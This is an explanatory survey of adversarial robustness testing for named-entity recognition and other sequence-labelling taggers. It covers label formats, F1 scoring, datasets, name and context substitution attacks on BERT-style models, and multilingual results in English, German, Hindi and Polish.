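# Adversarial robustness of named-entity recognition and other sequence-labelling models across languages

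## What sequence-labelling models do and how robustness is measured

Sequence labelling is the task of giving every word in a text a label. Its best-known form is named-entity recognition (NER), which finds names and classifies them by type, such as person, location or organisation. NER is used in question answering, information retrieval and machine translation. A tagger, or sequence-labelling model, may do very well on clean newspaper text but still miss a mistyped city name or mislabel a surname absent from its training data. Research on adversarial robustness measures how much such changes to the input reduce accuracy. In *A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs*, Srinivasan and Vajjala (2023) wrote that they knew of no earlier research of this kind on NER outside English. Translating the tests is not enough to extend them to other languages, because languages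 differ in script, in what counts as a word and in where their labelled data came from.

### One label per word

Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, which describes a competition for English and German taggers, give a short example with three names. In the BIO format its labels look like this:

| Word | U.N. | official | Ekeus | heads | for | Baghdad | . |
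|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | B-ORG | O | B-PER | O | O | B-LOC | O |

B- marks the first word of an entity, I- any further word inside it, and O every word outside. A two-word name such as "Barack Obama" gets B-PER I-PER. Without the B- tag, two neighbouring names of the same type would look like one long name. The original CoNLL files used an older variant, with B- only in that situation and I- for all other entity words. Younes (2025), in *DeformAr*, a thesis comparing Arabic and English NER, notes that papers have called both variants BIO and often do not say which they mean. BIO here means the version in the table.

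Part-of-speech tagging has the same form but simpler labels. Each label covers one word, so "heads" is tagged as a verb and "for" as a preposition. Slot filling, which voice assistants use to interpret requests, labels spans that can be several words long. In "book a table in Leeds for Friday evening", "Leeds" fills a city slot and "Friday evening" fills a time slot.

### From text to labels

Much of the evidence on robustness concerns fine-tuned encoders. An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each piece of the text. Its developers first train it on a large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then adds a small output layer and trains the model further on labelled sentences. The standard example is BERT, which Google released in 2018, and Younes explains how it works.

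A subword tokeniser first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. English BERT has about 30,000 of them; common words stay whole and rare ones come apart, how badly depending a good deal on the language and script. Each piece has a learned vector, to which the model adds another for its position in the sentence. Twelve layers, in the base version, then rewrite these vectors one after another. Inside each layer an attention mechanism computes a query, a key and a value vector for every piece and mixes the values according to how well queries match keys:

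attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector, and softmax turns the matching scores into weights that add up to one. After the last layer, each piece has a vector of 768 numbers that depends on the whole sentence.

The output layer computes a score for every possible label and, with another softmax, a probability. When a word is split into several pieces, the label usually comes from the first piece and the others are ignored, so the seven tokens above still get seven labels. Because this layer labels each word separately, it can put an I-LOC directly after an O, which BIO forbids. An optional conditional random field (CRF) layer makes this much rarer. It learns an extra score for every pair of neighbouring labels, adds these to the scores of the single labels, and picks the sequence with the highest total. Taggers built on older recurrent networks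 usually had a CRF layer, but BERT-style taggers often omit it.

Two multilingual encoders, both old by 2026, appear often in this literature. Multilingual BERT (mBERT) was trained on Wikipedia text in about a hundred languages, with one vocabulary for all of them. XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R), which Facebook's researchers released in 2019, covers about as many languages but was trained on far more text, taken from the web. Neither takes the language of a text as an input, so a model fine-tuned on English can label Hindi without further training, though not necessarily well.

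Because each vector depends on the whole sentence, changing one word can alter the label of another. Srinivasan and Vajjala show this with a publicly available English tagger and a sentence about a "costly blunder by Syria in four minutes". The tagger labelled "Syria" a location. When they replaced "Syria" with "Hyderabad", it labelled "Hyderabad" an organisation. When they also changed "minutes" to "hours", it labelled "Hyderabad" a location.

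### Scoring a tagger

For entities the standard measure is entity F1. Let TP be the number of predicted entities that match a correct one, FP the number that match none, and FN the number of correct entities that the tagger failed to produce. Then:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Strict scoring, the CoNLL rule, counts an entity as correct only if its boundaries and type are both exactly right. In the shortened example "Ekeus heads for Baghdad.", a tagger that finds both names but labels Baghdad an organisation gets one entity right. The predicted organisation is a false positive and the missed location is a false negative, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Span-only scoring ignores types, so F1 is 1.0. Token accuracy is 80%, because four of the five tokens, including the full stop, are labelled correctly.

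A boundary error can count twice under strict scoring. If the correct entity is "London office" and the tagger marks only "London", as in an example from Younes, only one word label is wrong, but strict scoring counts both a spurious entity and a missing one. Span-only scoring does the same. For this reason, Srinivasan and Vajjala also report more lenient scores, one of which accepts a partly correct span. The gap between strict and span-only scores can reveal class errors. Malmasi, Fang and colleagues (2022) report both scores for XLM-R in *MultiCoNER*, a multilingual dataset from Amazon. In Bangla, XLM-R's strict F1 was 0.397 and its span-only F1 was 0.570, so it had located many names but put them in the wrong class.

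With several entity types there are two ways to average. Micro F1 pools TP, FP and FN over all types and applies the formula once. Macro F1 applies it to each of the K types and takes the plain mean:

macro F1 = (F1₁ + F1₂ + … + F1_K) / K

Macro F1 gives rare and common entity types equal weight. On *MultiCoNER v2* (Fetahu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the dataset's successor with 33 entity types, XLM-R scored 0.70 micro F1 and 0.57 macro F1 in Swedish. Comparing one paper's micro F1 with another's macro F1 can therefore suggest a large difference in performance where there is none.

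Scores also depend on how the scoring program handles invalid label sequences. Suppose a tagger finds "Apple" and "London office" with the right types but writes I- where each B- should be. Younes describes two common treatments. One reads a stray I- as a B-, which gives this output full marks, and the other discards both entities, which gives an F1 of zero. If altered text causes a tagger without a CRF to produce more invalid sequences, the measured drop in F1 will depend partly on the scorer.

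### Measuring the damage

Robustness studies compare a clean score with a perturbed one, and there are two ways to write the difference:

absolute drop = clean F1 − perturbed F1

relative drop = (clean F1 − perturbed F1) / clean F1

They can disagree about which language suffered more. A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 is 10 points, or 11%. A fall from 0.60 to 0.52 is only 8 points, but 13%. (This is one reason among several why drops are hard to compare.)

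Studies of attacks often report a different quantity:

attack success rate = correct examples that the attack turns into errors / examples that were correct before the attack

Measuring an attack's success rate on a tagger requires choosing whether an example is a single entity or a whole sentence with all its labels right. A long sentence has many labels that the attack could corrupt, so the rate is probably higher when counted over sentences. It also rises with the number of changes the attack may try.

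The amount of noise needs the same care, because it can be measured by sentence or by word. Fetahu and colleagues put errors into 30% of the test sentences in seven languages. Their sampling rule gives each altered sentence one to four errors, about two on average, and sentences in the dataset average some 14 words, so roughly 4% of all words are affected. The test set could therefore be accurately described as having either 30% or 4% noise. Neither figure shows that most of the errors fall on names (85% in Chinese and 80% in the other languages).

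### Noise, altered test sets and attacks

Natural noise consists of real errors made by people and machines, such as typing mistakes, missing capitals and letters that a scanner misread. It is the closest match to the text a tagger processes in use, but it is hard to study across languages because researchers must collect and label it in each one, and the errors in Spanish differ from those in Chinese.

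Rule-based adversarial test sets are easier to make and repeat. Fetahu and colleagues make theirs with a program that imitates natural noise. It replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or one that looks similar, drops or doubles a letter, or swaps two letters. Srinivasan and Vajjala replace names with others of the same type, or use a language model to fill in up to three words around them. None of these procedures uses the tagger under test, so every model gets the same sentences, and the measured drop in performance is an average over one kind of change.

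A searched attack tries many changes to a sentence against a particular model and keeps one that causes an error. White-box attacks use the model's internals, such as its gradients, to choose the changes, while black-box attacks work without access to them. Srinivasan and Vajjala accurately call their own methods black-box, but they did not search for failures, as a reader could easily assume from the term. Because a search looks for the worst change within its budget, the same tagger may show a 60% attack success rate under a search and an average drop of five points under changes made without one. Sentences that cause errors in one model may also cause none in another.

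### Keeping the labels correct

All of this assumes label preservation, meaning that the labels are still known and correct after the change. This is fairly easy to arrange in sentence classification, where there is only one label to check. If "a dreadful film" becomes "an awful film", the review stays negative. In sequence labelling every word has a label, so small edits can misalign the words and labels. If "senior" is added before "official" in the U.N. sentence, the new word needs an O and every later label moves one place along. If a stray space splits "Baghdad" into "Bagh" and "dad", its B-LOC has to become B-LOC I-LOC. Otherwise the scorer will compare "dad" with the label of the full stop.

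Paraphrasing causes even more problems. Srinivasan and Vajjala ran about 500 English sentences from each of three datasets through a commercial paraphrasing tool, then matched the names in the output to the original labels. The tool sometimes changed "United States" to "U.S." or divided the words differently, and they dropped any sentence where the matching failed. This left 373 to 399 sentences per dataset, a loss of a fifth to a quarter. The dropped sentences were presumably among the more heavily rewritten ones, so the remaining test set may be easier than a fully paraphrased one.

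A label can also be doubtful when the alignment is perfect. Srinivasan and Vajjala shuffled names of the same type, which turned "told Reuters" into "told Watford". The label remains organisation because Watford was one in its original sentence, presumably as a football club, but a reader of the new sentence might fairly call it a town. The Hyderabad example has a similar weakness. A costly blunder in four minutes sounds like a match report, and the CoNLL annotators labelled city clubs as organisations, so the tagger's answer is more reasonable than it looks.

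Words are less stable units outside English. Arabic attaches "and" to the following word, as Younes notes, so "and Bahrain" is one written word. Adding or removing "and" therefore changes the name token, even though the edit seems to affect only the context. For Chinese, MultiCoNER labels single characters, which avoids the need to define word boundaries.

### The datasets

CoNLL-2003 contains English text from 1996 Reuters news and German text from the 1992 newspaper *Frankfurter Rundschau*. People at the University of Antwerp labelled both by hand, using four entity types: persons, locations, organisations and a miscellaneous class that includes adjectives such as "Italian". The training sets hold 14,987 English and 12,705 German sentences. The manual labels make the dataset a good point of reference, but it covers only two related languages, both in the Latin alphabet.

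WikiANN, introduced in *Cross-lingual Name Tagging and Linking for 282 Languages* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), covers nearly all of Wikipedia's languages without hand-labelling text in each. Pan and colleagues classified English Wikipedia pages by type with the help of a knowledge base (an entry with a birth date is probably a person), used Wikipedia's cross-language links to carry the types over to other languages, and labelled the hyperlinks that pointed to those pages. An automatic tagger then filled in names without links. The resulting data is silver-standard, and Pan and colleagues warned that scores on it are not directly comparable with scores on hand-labelled text. The commonly downloaded version, from Rahimi and colleagues' *Massively Multilingual Transfer for NER* (2019), has 176 languages and, unlike ordinary text, roughly equal numbers of persons, locations and organisations.

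Lignos, Holley and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages*, object to using WikiANN as a benchmark at all. In the English data they found "If I were a boy" labelled as an organisation and "were promoted" as a location, though they concede that such cases may make up less than 1% of it. A more serious problem for robustness tests is that 1,163 of the 1,517 "sentences" in the full Kinyarwanda data consist of a single name, so a test that rewrites the context has nothing to rewrite. WikiANN is also weaker training material than its size suggests. In *Does Synthetic Data Help Named Entity Recognition for Low-Resource Languages?* (2025), Danish taggers trained on 20,000 WikiANN sentences scored 0.72 and 0.71 in two set-ups, compared with 0.83 and 0.85 for those trained on 4,383 higher-quality sentences.

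The first version of MultiCoNER covers eleven languages (Bangla, Chinese, Dutch, English, Farsi, German, Hindi, Korean, Russian, Spanish and Turkish), six entity types and three kinds of text (Wikipedia sentences, questions and search queries). Malmasi and colleagues generated the labels automatically from Wikipedia links and the Wikidata database, and measured 94% accuracy in a check of 400 English sentences. They also lowercased all the text, which removes a strong clue to entities in English but changes nothing in Hindi or Chinese, which have no capitals.

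Much of MultiCoNER is translated English. For Bangla, Chinese, German and Hindi, Malmasi and colleagues machine-translated the Wikipedia sentences but kept the names out of the translation. For all ten languages other than English, they translated question and query templates and filled the gaps with names in the target language. Wikipedia sentences make up 46% of the English test set but 14% of the Turkish one, so overall scores in the two languages are not directly comparable. XLM-R's micro F1 was 0.627 in English and 0.468 in Turkish overall, but 0.789 and 0.768 on the Wikipedia sentences alone.

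The second version uses only Wikipedia text, according to *SemEval-2023 Task 2* (2023), the report on the competition that used it. This version drops Dutch, Korean, Russian and Turkish and adds French, Italian, Portuguese, Swedish and Ukrainian, for twelve languages in all. The Bangla, Chinese, German and Hindi sentences are again translations from English. XLM-R scored higher in Hindi (0.77) than in English (0.61), the reverse of the first version. Fetahu and colleagues attribute the high Hindi score to a small test set of translated sentences. The English test set also contains the artificial typing errors and the Hindi one does not, but that cannot be the main reason for the gap, since XLM-R also scored 0.61 in Farsi, which has no added errors.

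## How test sentences are altered: names, context and searched attacks

Researchers alter test sentences for taggers mainly by replacing the names, changing the words around them, or running a program that searches for a change that makes a particular tagger fail. The best-documented tests date from 2020 to 2022. Nearly all used English text, and none tested a generative language model. The taggers were fine-tuned encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa (BERT's design with longer training on more text) or older recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word. Several tests draw on OntoNotes, a large hand-labelled collection of news, conversation and web text. Its 18 entity types include a geopolitical type for countries, states and cities.

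### Replacing names

A program replaces each labelled name with another of the same type and adjusts the number of B- and I- labels to fit the new name. The new name may come from elsewhere in the dataset, from a gazetteer (a list of names of one type) or from a database such as Wikidata.

In *RockNER*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021) used Wikidata to change "I thank my Beijing friends and wish everyone a Happy New Year" to "I thank my Bari friends and wish everyone a Happy Casimir Pulaski Day". An entity-linking program matched "Beijing" to its Wikidata entry, which classes it as a big city, and they replaced it with another big city chosen at random. Choosing by OntoNotes label alone could replace a city with a country, since both have the same label, and many sentences about a city make no sense about a country. For people, they combined first, middle and last names at random.

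They gave candidate names to the taggers under test as one-name sentences and kept only those that the taggers mislabelled. On the altered OntoNotes test set, the best of six taggers, RoBERTa with a CRF layer, fell from an F1 of 0.924 to 0.634. The weakest, a recurrent network, fell from 0.846 to 0.405. A random sample of Wikidata names would probably lower the scores less, since it would not be limited to names the taggers already got wrong.

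Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Entity-Switched Datasets*, varied the national origin of the names, for example changing "Hassan Abbas" to "Ritwika Tomar" in "Defender Hassan Abbas rose to intercept". In their main test, they gave every person in the English CoNLL-2003 test set the same name, scored the taggers, and repeated this with 20 typical names for each of the world's most populous countries. They computed F1 over words rather than whole entities, so the scores are not comparable with RockNER's.

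| Names inserted | Recurrent network | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | 0.967 | 0.982 |
| United States, common | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| India | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| Nigeria | 0.941 | 0.938 |
| United States, difficult | 0.902 | 0.923 |
| Indonesia | 0.887 | 0.920 |
| Vietnam | 0.842 | 0.898 |

Common American and Indian names were easier to recognise than the originals. BERT's precision stayed near 98% throughout, so almost all of the drop in its score came from names it missed. The difficult American names include Native American and African American ones and names that are also places or ordinary words, such as Madison and Brown. The recurrent network scored 0.378 with "Trinity Washington" in every slot and 0.379 with the Vietnamese name "My On". Both names consist of words that are common in English in other uses, which suggests that a misleading name can lower scores more than an unfamiliar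 one.

In *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?*, Vajjala and Balasubramaniam (2022) made six altered versions of the OntoNotes test set, five of them with Faker, a program that generates names by country. "Russia's backing of Kostunica" became "Russia's backing of Arnav" in one version and "Russia's backing of Pol" in another. Substituting Thai women's names lowered the person F1 of three widely used taggers by 10 to 13 points, but their overall F1 by only 2 to 3, because most entities in the test set are not people.

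Taggers did worse on places, with geopolitical F1 falling by 22 to 27 points in the version with Irish place names ("the ringroads in Beijing" became "the ringroads in Galway"). Vajjala and Balasubramaniam suggest that taggers memorise places more than people, since 76% of the words in the test set's geopolitical names also occur in the training data, compared with 61% for people. The way they built the names may also have contributed. In place names of several words, they replaced every word after the first with a generated place suffix, so some of the new places were probably not real.

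### Changing the context

BERT was trained to predict hidden words, so it can also suggest replacements for the words outside the names. Lin and colleagues hid up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs in a sentence and had BERT fill the gaps from left to right. They chose from the guesses ranked 100th to 200th, which are less expected than the top guesses but usually still grammatical. The sentence about Bari then read "I admire my Bari roommates and wish everyone a Happy Casimir Pulaski Day". From several versions of each sentence, they kept one that lowered the recurrent network's score and tested all six taggers on it.

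Changing only the context lowered F1 far less than changing the names. RoBERTa's F1 fell from 0.924 to 0.872 and the recurrent network's from 0.846 to 0.773. When both names and context were changed, the models scored 0.585 and 0.324. The separate changes also caused errors on different entities. Of all the entities mislabelled when only the names or only the context changed, just 4% were mislabelled in both of those tests.

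Lin and colleagues replaced every name with one chosen because taggers failed on it, but they changed at most three other words, so these drops don't show that names matter five times as much as context. Replacing one of those other words can also leave the clue intact, since "my ... roommates" points to a place or a group of people about as clearly as "my ... friends" does.

Paraphrasing also changes word order, but it can reword the names too. *SeqAttack* (Simoncini and Spanakis, 2021), a software framework for attacking taggers, includes an existing paraphrase generator called SCPN. It accepts any paraphrase that preserves at least one of the original names, and labels as O every word that was not part of a name in the original sentence. Under this rule, a tagger that correctly found a reworded name would be penalised.

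### Searching for a failure

A search needs a way to choose which words to change, a supply of substitutes, and a test for rejecting bad sentences. Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021), in *Breaking BERT*, attacked one entity at a time, as follows:

1. Delete each word outside the names in turn, apart from stop words such as "the", and rank the words by how much each deletion weakens the correct label.
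2. Take the top-ranked word and collect up to 50 synonyms, using word vectors designed to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. The threshold admits "obtained" for "bought" but excludes "forfeited".
3. Reject any synonym with a different part of speech, and any that makes the new sentence too unlike the original according to a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector. The cosine similarity of the two vectors must be at least 0.8.
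4. If a remaining synonym changes the entity's label completely, stop. If none does, keep the synonym that most reduces the score of the correct label and go on to the next word.

For the ranking, let F_Y(X) be the tagger's raw score (before softmax) for the correct label Y in sentence X, and let X₋w be the sentence without word w. The importance of w is:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X₋w)

If deleting w makes the tagger choose a wrong label Z, they add the rise in that label's score, F_Z(X₋w) − F_Z(X). For a name of several words, they sum the importance of w over all the words in the name.

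In one of their examples, "The Republic of China bought flowers" becomes "The Republic of China purchased flowers", and the tagger then labels only "China" as a location. On CoNLL-2003, the search made BERT completely mislabel 36% of the entities it had previously labelled correctly. On W-NUT 2017, a set of online discussions with many unusual names, the figure was 42%. Replacing a single word was enough in more than three-quarters of cases. That word was usually one or two places from the name and was often a verb.

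When Dirkson and colleagues removed the word ranking, the attack's success rate on CoNLL-2003 fell from 37% to under 10%. Without the ranking, the search also changed half as many words, so the order in which it tried them may not explain the whole drop.

Some of the successful attacks relied on bad English. Two judges with a background in linguistics each rated a set of CoNLL sentences for grammar on a five-point scale. One judge's ratings averaged 3.51 for original sentences and 3.05 for altered ones, and the other's averaged 4.34 and 3.68. In "to vie for top UN post", the search replaced "vie" with "existence", because *vie* is French for "life".

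Dirkson and colleagues also replaced each name with up to 50 others of the same type from the dataset, searching for one that caused an error. BERT mislabelled at least one replacement for 97.5% of the entities in CoNLL-2003. Its error rate on any single replacement could be much lower. If each had an independent 7% chance of causing an error, 50 tries would produce at least one error about 97% of the time.

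SeqAttack adapts searches from text classification to taggers. Its measure of progress averages over the n words that belong to names:

score = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_n) / n

Here g is 1 for a word the tagger now mislabels. For a word it still labels correctly, g is 1 minus the probability it gives the correct label. Words outside names contribute nothing, so a change that makes the tagger label one as an entity does not count.

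Simoncini and Spanakis ran several attacks on BERT with 256 CoNLL-2003 sentences, allowing 512 queries and two minutes per sentence. They counted an attack as successful if BERT mislabelled at least one entity in the sentence. Dirkson and colleagues counted success for each entity separately, so the two sets of success rates are not comparable.

| Attack | What it may change | Success rate | Words changed |
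|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug, names included | Up to 5 letters | 78% | 24% |
| BERT-Attack | Words outside names, by replacement | 44% | 22% |
| CLARE | Words outside names, by replacement and insertion | 37% | 70% |
| DeepWordBug, names protected | Up to 5 letters outside names | 27% | 18% |
| SCPN | The whole sentence, by paraphrase | 18% | 66% |

The same letter edits succeeded almost three times as often when they could touch the names.

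In *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement*, Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues used a white-box attack that ranks words using the tagger's gradients. Replacing "matches" with "games" in "Ronaldo will play nine matches against Manchester United" made the tagger label Ronaldo an organisation. The attack's success rate on CoNLL-2003 was 36% with at most one replaced word, 45% with two and 54% with three.

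### Do taggers memorise names?

Lin and colleagues concluded that taggers tend to memorise name patterns and do not reason from context. A tagger that only looked names up would miss nearly all entities if their names were replaced with unfamiliar ones. Changing the context would not affect its output, so a search for context words that cause errors would never succeed.

RoBERTa still reached 0.634 on names chosen for their difficulty, and searched attacks that changed only the context often succeeded. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam also replaced every person's name with "Dodo". SparkNLP's person F1 fell from 0.931 to 0.830, but that of Stanza, a recurrent tagger, barely moved (0.933 to 0.930), although Stanza is very unlikely to have memorised "Dodo" as a person.

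It may have relied on the capital letter, however. Das and Paik (2022), in *Resilience of Named Entity Recognition Models Under Adversarial Attack*, tested four English taggers on five datasets and found large losses when they removed all capitals. The losses were only slightly smaller when they capitalised as many random words as the text had words in names. Capitals thus give English taggers a clue to where a name is that doesn't depend on memorising the name or interpreting the sentence.

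In *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020) directly tested a weaker claim, that the name matters more than the context. They fine-tuned one BERT model on isolated words and another on ordinary sentences. When testing the second model, they replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, so that the model had to label it from context. On CoNLL-2003, BERT's word-level F1 was 0.925 with everything visible, 0.803 with only the word and 0.516 with only the context.

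On MUC-6, an older set of news articles, the word-only and context-only scores were almost equal, at 0.765 and 0.735. Honorifics are a better explanation for the larger gap on CoNLL-2003 than the overlap between its training and test names, to which Agarwal and colleagues attribute it. By their count, the overlap is the same in both datasets, about 64% of the words in names, whereas a title such as "Mr." precedes 35% of the people in the MUC-6 test set and fewer than 3% of those in CoNLL-2003. How far a tagger appears to depend on names therefore varies with how informative the surrounding text is. The context-only scores may also be too low, because the placeholder did not appear in BERT's fine-tuning data.

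People also often need to see a name to label it correctly. Agarwal and colleagues took 200 words that a context-only recurrent network had mislabelled and showed annotators the sentences with those words hidden. The majority chose the right label for only 23.5% of the words. Relying on the name is often sensible, and a tagger that ignored it would do worse on most text.

Jin and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this. Context words made up 83% of all words in CoNLL-2003 but 99% of the words their gradient method ranked as most important. If these rankings reflect all the labels in a sentence, most of which are O, a context word could rank highly because it matters for its own O label. The result would then not be evidence that context decides the type of a name.

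### When the new name does not fit

Replacing a name can make its correct label ambiguous, as in "told Watford". *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "James won the league", where only the name shows that the winner is a person. If an unfamiliar surname replaced "James", the winner could also be a club.

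Making a sentence false does not by itself spoil the test. Dirkson and colleagues point out that if "China" replaces "Japan" in "Tokyo is the capital of Japan", the last word is still plainly a country. Their random draws also replaced "U.S." with Tavildara, a village in Tajikistan, and the resulting sentence may no longer fit what a reader expects of the entity type. RockNER's narrow classes avoid such cases but leave some ambiguity. Bari is also the name of a people of South Sudan, and OntoNotes has a separate type for nationalities and similar groups, so "my Bari friends" has two defensible labels. RoBERTa's errors increased most in confusing geopolitical names with other locations, such as mountains, and the context often fits both.

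Das and Paik swapped names across types, so that "London" could replace a person's name. They fault the taggers for still labelling it a location and ignoring the local context, but most readers would probably also label it a location and assume the sentence was a mistake. In another test, they placed names at random in the text and treated a larger drop in performance as better, reasoning that a tagger that uses context should do worse when the context is meaningless. Neither test preserves labels, so neither drop is a clean measure of robustness.

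More careful replacement makes the altered sentences more plausible. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced people, locations and organisations together in CoNLL-2003, they sorted the organisations by hand into banks, airlines, newspapers, sports teams and other types, so that a newspaper would not replace a bank. BERT's word-level F1 still fell from 0.944 to 0.915 with Indian names and 0.882 with Vietnamese ones. A few of the recurrent network's errors are hard to attribute to ambiguity, such as labelling the newspaper *Hari Bhoomi* a person even though the word "newspaper" came directly before the name.

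Ghaddar and colleagues collected 5,275 unaltered Wikipedia sentences in which the context makes an entity's type clear but its name suggests a different one, such as "Gonzales is a small city in Ascension Parish, Louisiana". They started from names that Wikipedia lists with several meanings. They kept a sentence if a widely used tagger confidently mislabelled the name but a simple model given only the neighbouring words labelled it correctly. A human checker then removed the 1.3% of sentences that had annotation errors or an unclear type.

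After training on CoNLL-2003, BERT scored 0.755 on these sentences, and three recurrent taggers scored between 0.276 and 0.383. All of them scored above 0.98 on control sentences that used the same names in the expected sense. Neither a larger BERT nor one trained on OntoNotes, which is four times the size of CoNLL-2003, did better. The 0.755 doesn't measure performance on ordinary text, because sentences were included only if another tagger got them wrong. But the names are real and the context is enough to identify their type, so this is the fairest of the English tests of memorisation. Fine-tuned encoders do use context to decide the type of a name, but in about a quarter of these difficult cases they still choose the name's familiar type.

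### What each method needs from a language

Name replacement requires lists of names sorted by type, preferably into narrow classes. It is easiest in English, where names rarely change form. In Polish, "in Warsaw" is *w Warszawie* and "in Kraków" is *w Krakowie*, but a gazetteer lists only *Warszawa* and *Kraków*, so inserting the listed form produces an ungrammatical sentence. Polish past-tense verbs also agree with the gender of the subject, so replacing a man's name with a woman's can leave the verb in the wrong form.

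Refilling the context requires a masked language model and a part-of-speech tagger to pick the words. Multilingual encoders can refill the context in many languages, but they predict one subword piece at a time. mBERT splits Chinese text into single characters, so masking and refilling one piece may replace half a word and leave a combination of characters that does not exist.

Searches over context words need the most language-specific resources. Dirkson and colleagues used English tools to tag parts of speech and measure sentence similarity, although they describe their method as largely language-independent, requiring only a suitable source of synonyms. Their similarity threshold of 0.8 is also specific to one encoder. Another encoder would produce a different distribution of similarity scores, so the same threshold would admit better or worse sentences.

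These requirements help explain why most of the tests were in English even where labelled text existed in other languages. OntoNotes also contains Chinese and Arabic, but RockNER was built on its English part. Srinivasan and Vajjala later replaced names and refilled context in German and Hindi sentences.

Walkowiak (2025), in *Resilience of Named Entity Recognition models against adversarial attacks*, adapted Dirkson and colleagues' method to Polish, using Polish word vectors for the synonyms and a different sentence encoder. The study compares Liner2, a CRF tagger with hand-designed features, with WiNER, which builds on a Polish RoBERTa. Neither tagger returned scores for its labels, so Walkowiak masked words one at a time and ranked them by how many predicted entities changed. The F1 scores below cover the labels of all words, including those outside names. They describe a set of altered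 sentences, with up to five replacements per name, rather than the worst case for each entity. KPWr is a mixed collection of Polish texts, and CEN contains economics texts.

| Dataset | Tagger | Original | New name | New context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPWr | Liner2 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| KPWr | WiNER | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| CEN | Liner2 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| CEN | WiNER | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

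As in English, new names did much more damage than new context. Walkowiak took the names from other sentences and does not mention adjusting their case endings, so some of that damage may come from broken grammar.

Walkowiak concludes that the CRF tagger, Liner2, is more robust than WiNER. Its scores fell less when names changed, but with new context WiNER remained ahead on both datasets. Liner2's scores were also lower to begin with. It missed 34% of the names in KPWr before any attack, compared with 5% for WiNER, and 22% after name replacement, compared with 9%. For anonymising documents, a use that Walkowiak mentions, WiNER would leave fewer names exposed even under attack.

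## Altered test sets in English, German and Hindi

Srinivasan and Vajjala made 27 altered test sets from six datasets (three English, two German and one Hindi). They chose languages they knew well enough to read the errors. Taggers lost accuracy in all three languages, but the size of the loss depended so heavily on the dataset and the tagger that the scores are a poor guide to which language is hardest.

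### Datasets, alterations and taggers

The English datasets are CoNLL-2003, the first version of MultiCoNER, and W-NUT 2017, which contains posts from Twitter, YouTube and Reddit. The German ones are CoNLL-2003 and MultiCoNER, and the Hindi one is MultiCoNER. The altered CoNLL and W-NUT sets come from the ordinary test sets, which have 3,684 sentences for CoNLL English, 3,160 for CoNLL German and 1,287 for W-NUT. MultiCoNER's English test set has 217,818 sentences, so the altered MultiCoNER sets come from the much smaller development sets, which have 800 sentences per language. The paper doesn't state whether the original MultiCoNER scores come from the same 800 sentences. The English score of 0.81 suggests that they do, since XLM-R reached only 0.627 on the full test set.

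They altered the sentences in five ways:

- **Shuffled names.** Names of the same type trade places across the test set.
- **Faker names.** New people and places replace the old ones, but organisations and other types stay. The names are American, Canadian or Indian in English, German, Austrian or Swiss in German, and Indian in Hindi.
- **Masking.** A language model refills up to three random words outside the names, so that "told Reuters." becomes "tells Reuters,".
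- **Paraphrase.** The commercial tool Quillbot rewrites the sentence, for example changing "linked to politics" to "political in nature".
- **Masking plus shuffled names.** Both changes apply to the same sentence.

The researchers paraphrased only the English datasets because they knew of no reliable paraphrasing tool for German or Hindi. Each English dataset therefore has five altered versions, while each German or Hindi dataset has four.

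The masking is cruder than in RockNER, because any word or punctuation mark outside a name could change. In the printed example of masking plus shuffled names, "linked to politics" became "connected in politics" and both quotation marks became the word "now". These four changes exceed the stated limit of three. The Flair library's English tagger still labelled every name correctly in all versions of this sentence, including "Watford" as an organisation.

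For English they used ready-made taggers from TNER, a library of fine-tuned encoders, with a separate tagger for each dataset. They found TNER's taggers for other languages too weak, so for German and Hindi they fine-tuned uncased mBERT, which ignores capitals. On CoNLL they also tested Stanza and Flair in English and German.

### The scores

All the scores below are strict micro F1.

| Dataset | Tagger | Original | Shuffled names | Faker names | Masked | Paraphrased | Masked and shuffled |
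|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English CoNLL | TNER | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| English CoNLL | Stanza | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| English CoNLL | Flair | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| English MultiCoNER | TNER | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| English W-NUT | TNER | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| German CoNLL | mBERT | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 | – | 0.75 |
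| German CoNLL | Stanza | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.81 | – | 0.80 |
| German CoNLL | Flair | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81 | – | 0.76 |
| German MultiCoNER | mBERT | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.53 | – | 0.50 |
| Hindi MultiCoNER | mBERT | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.52 | – | 0.48 |

With masking plus shuffled names, TNER lost 9 points on English CoNLL and mBERT lost 8 on German CoNLL, about 10% of the clean score in each case. On MultiCoNER, the drop was 4 points in English, 14 in Hindi and 20 in German. German therefore looks about as robust as English on CoNLL but far less robust on MultiCoNER, so testing on only one of them could be misleading.

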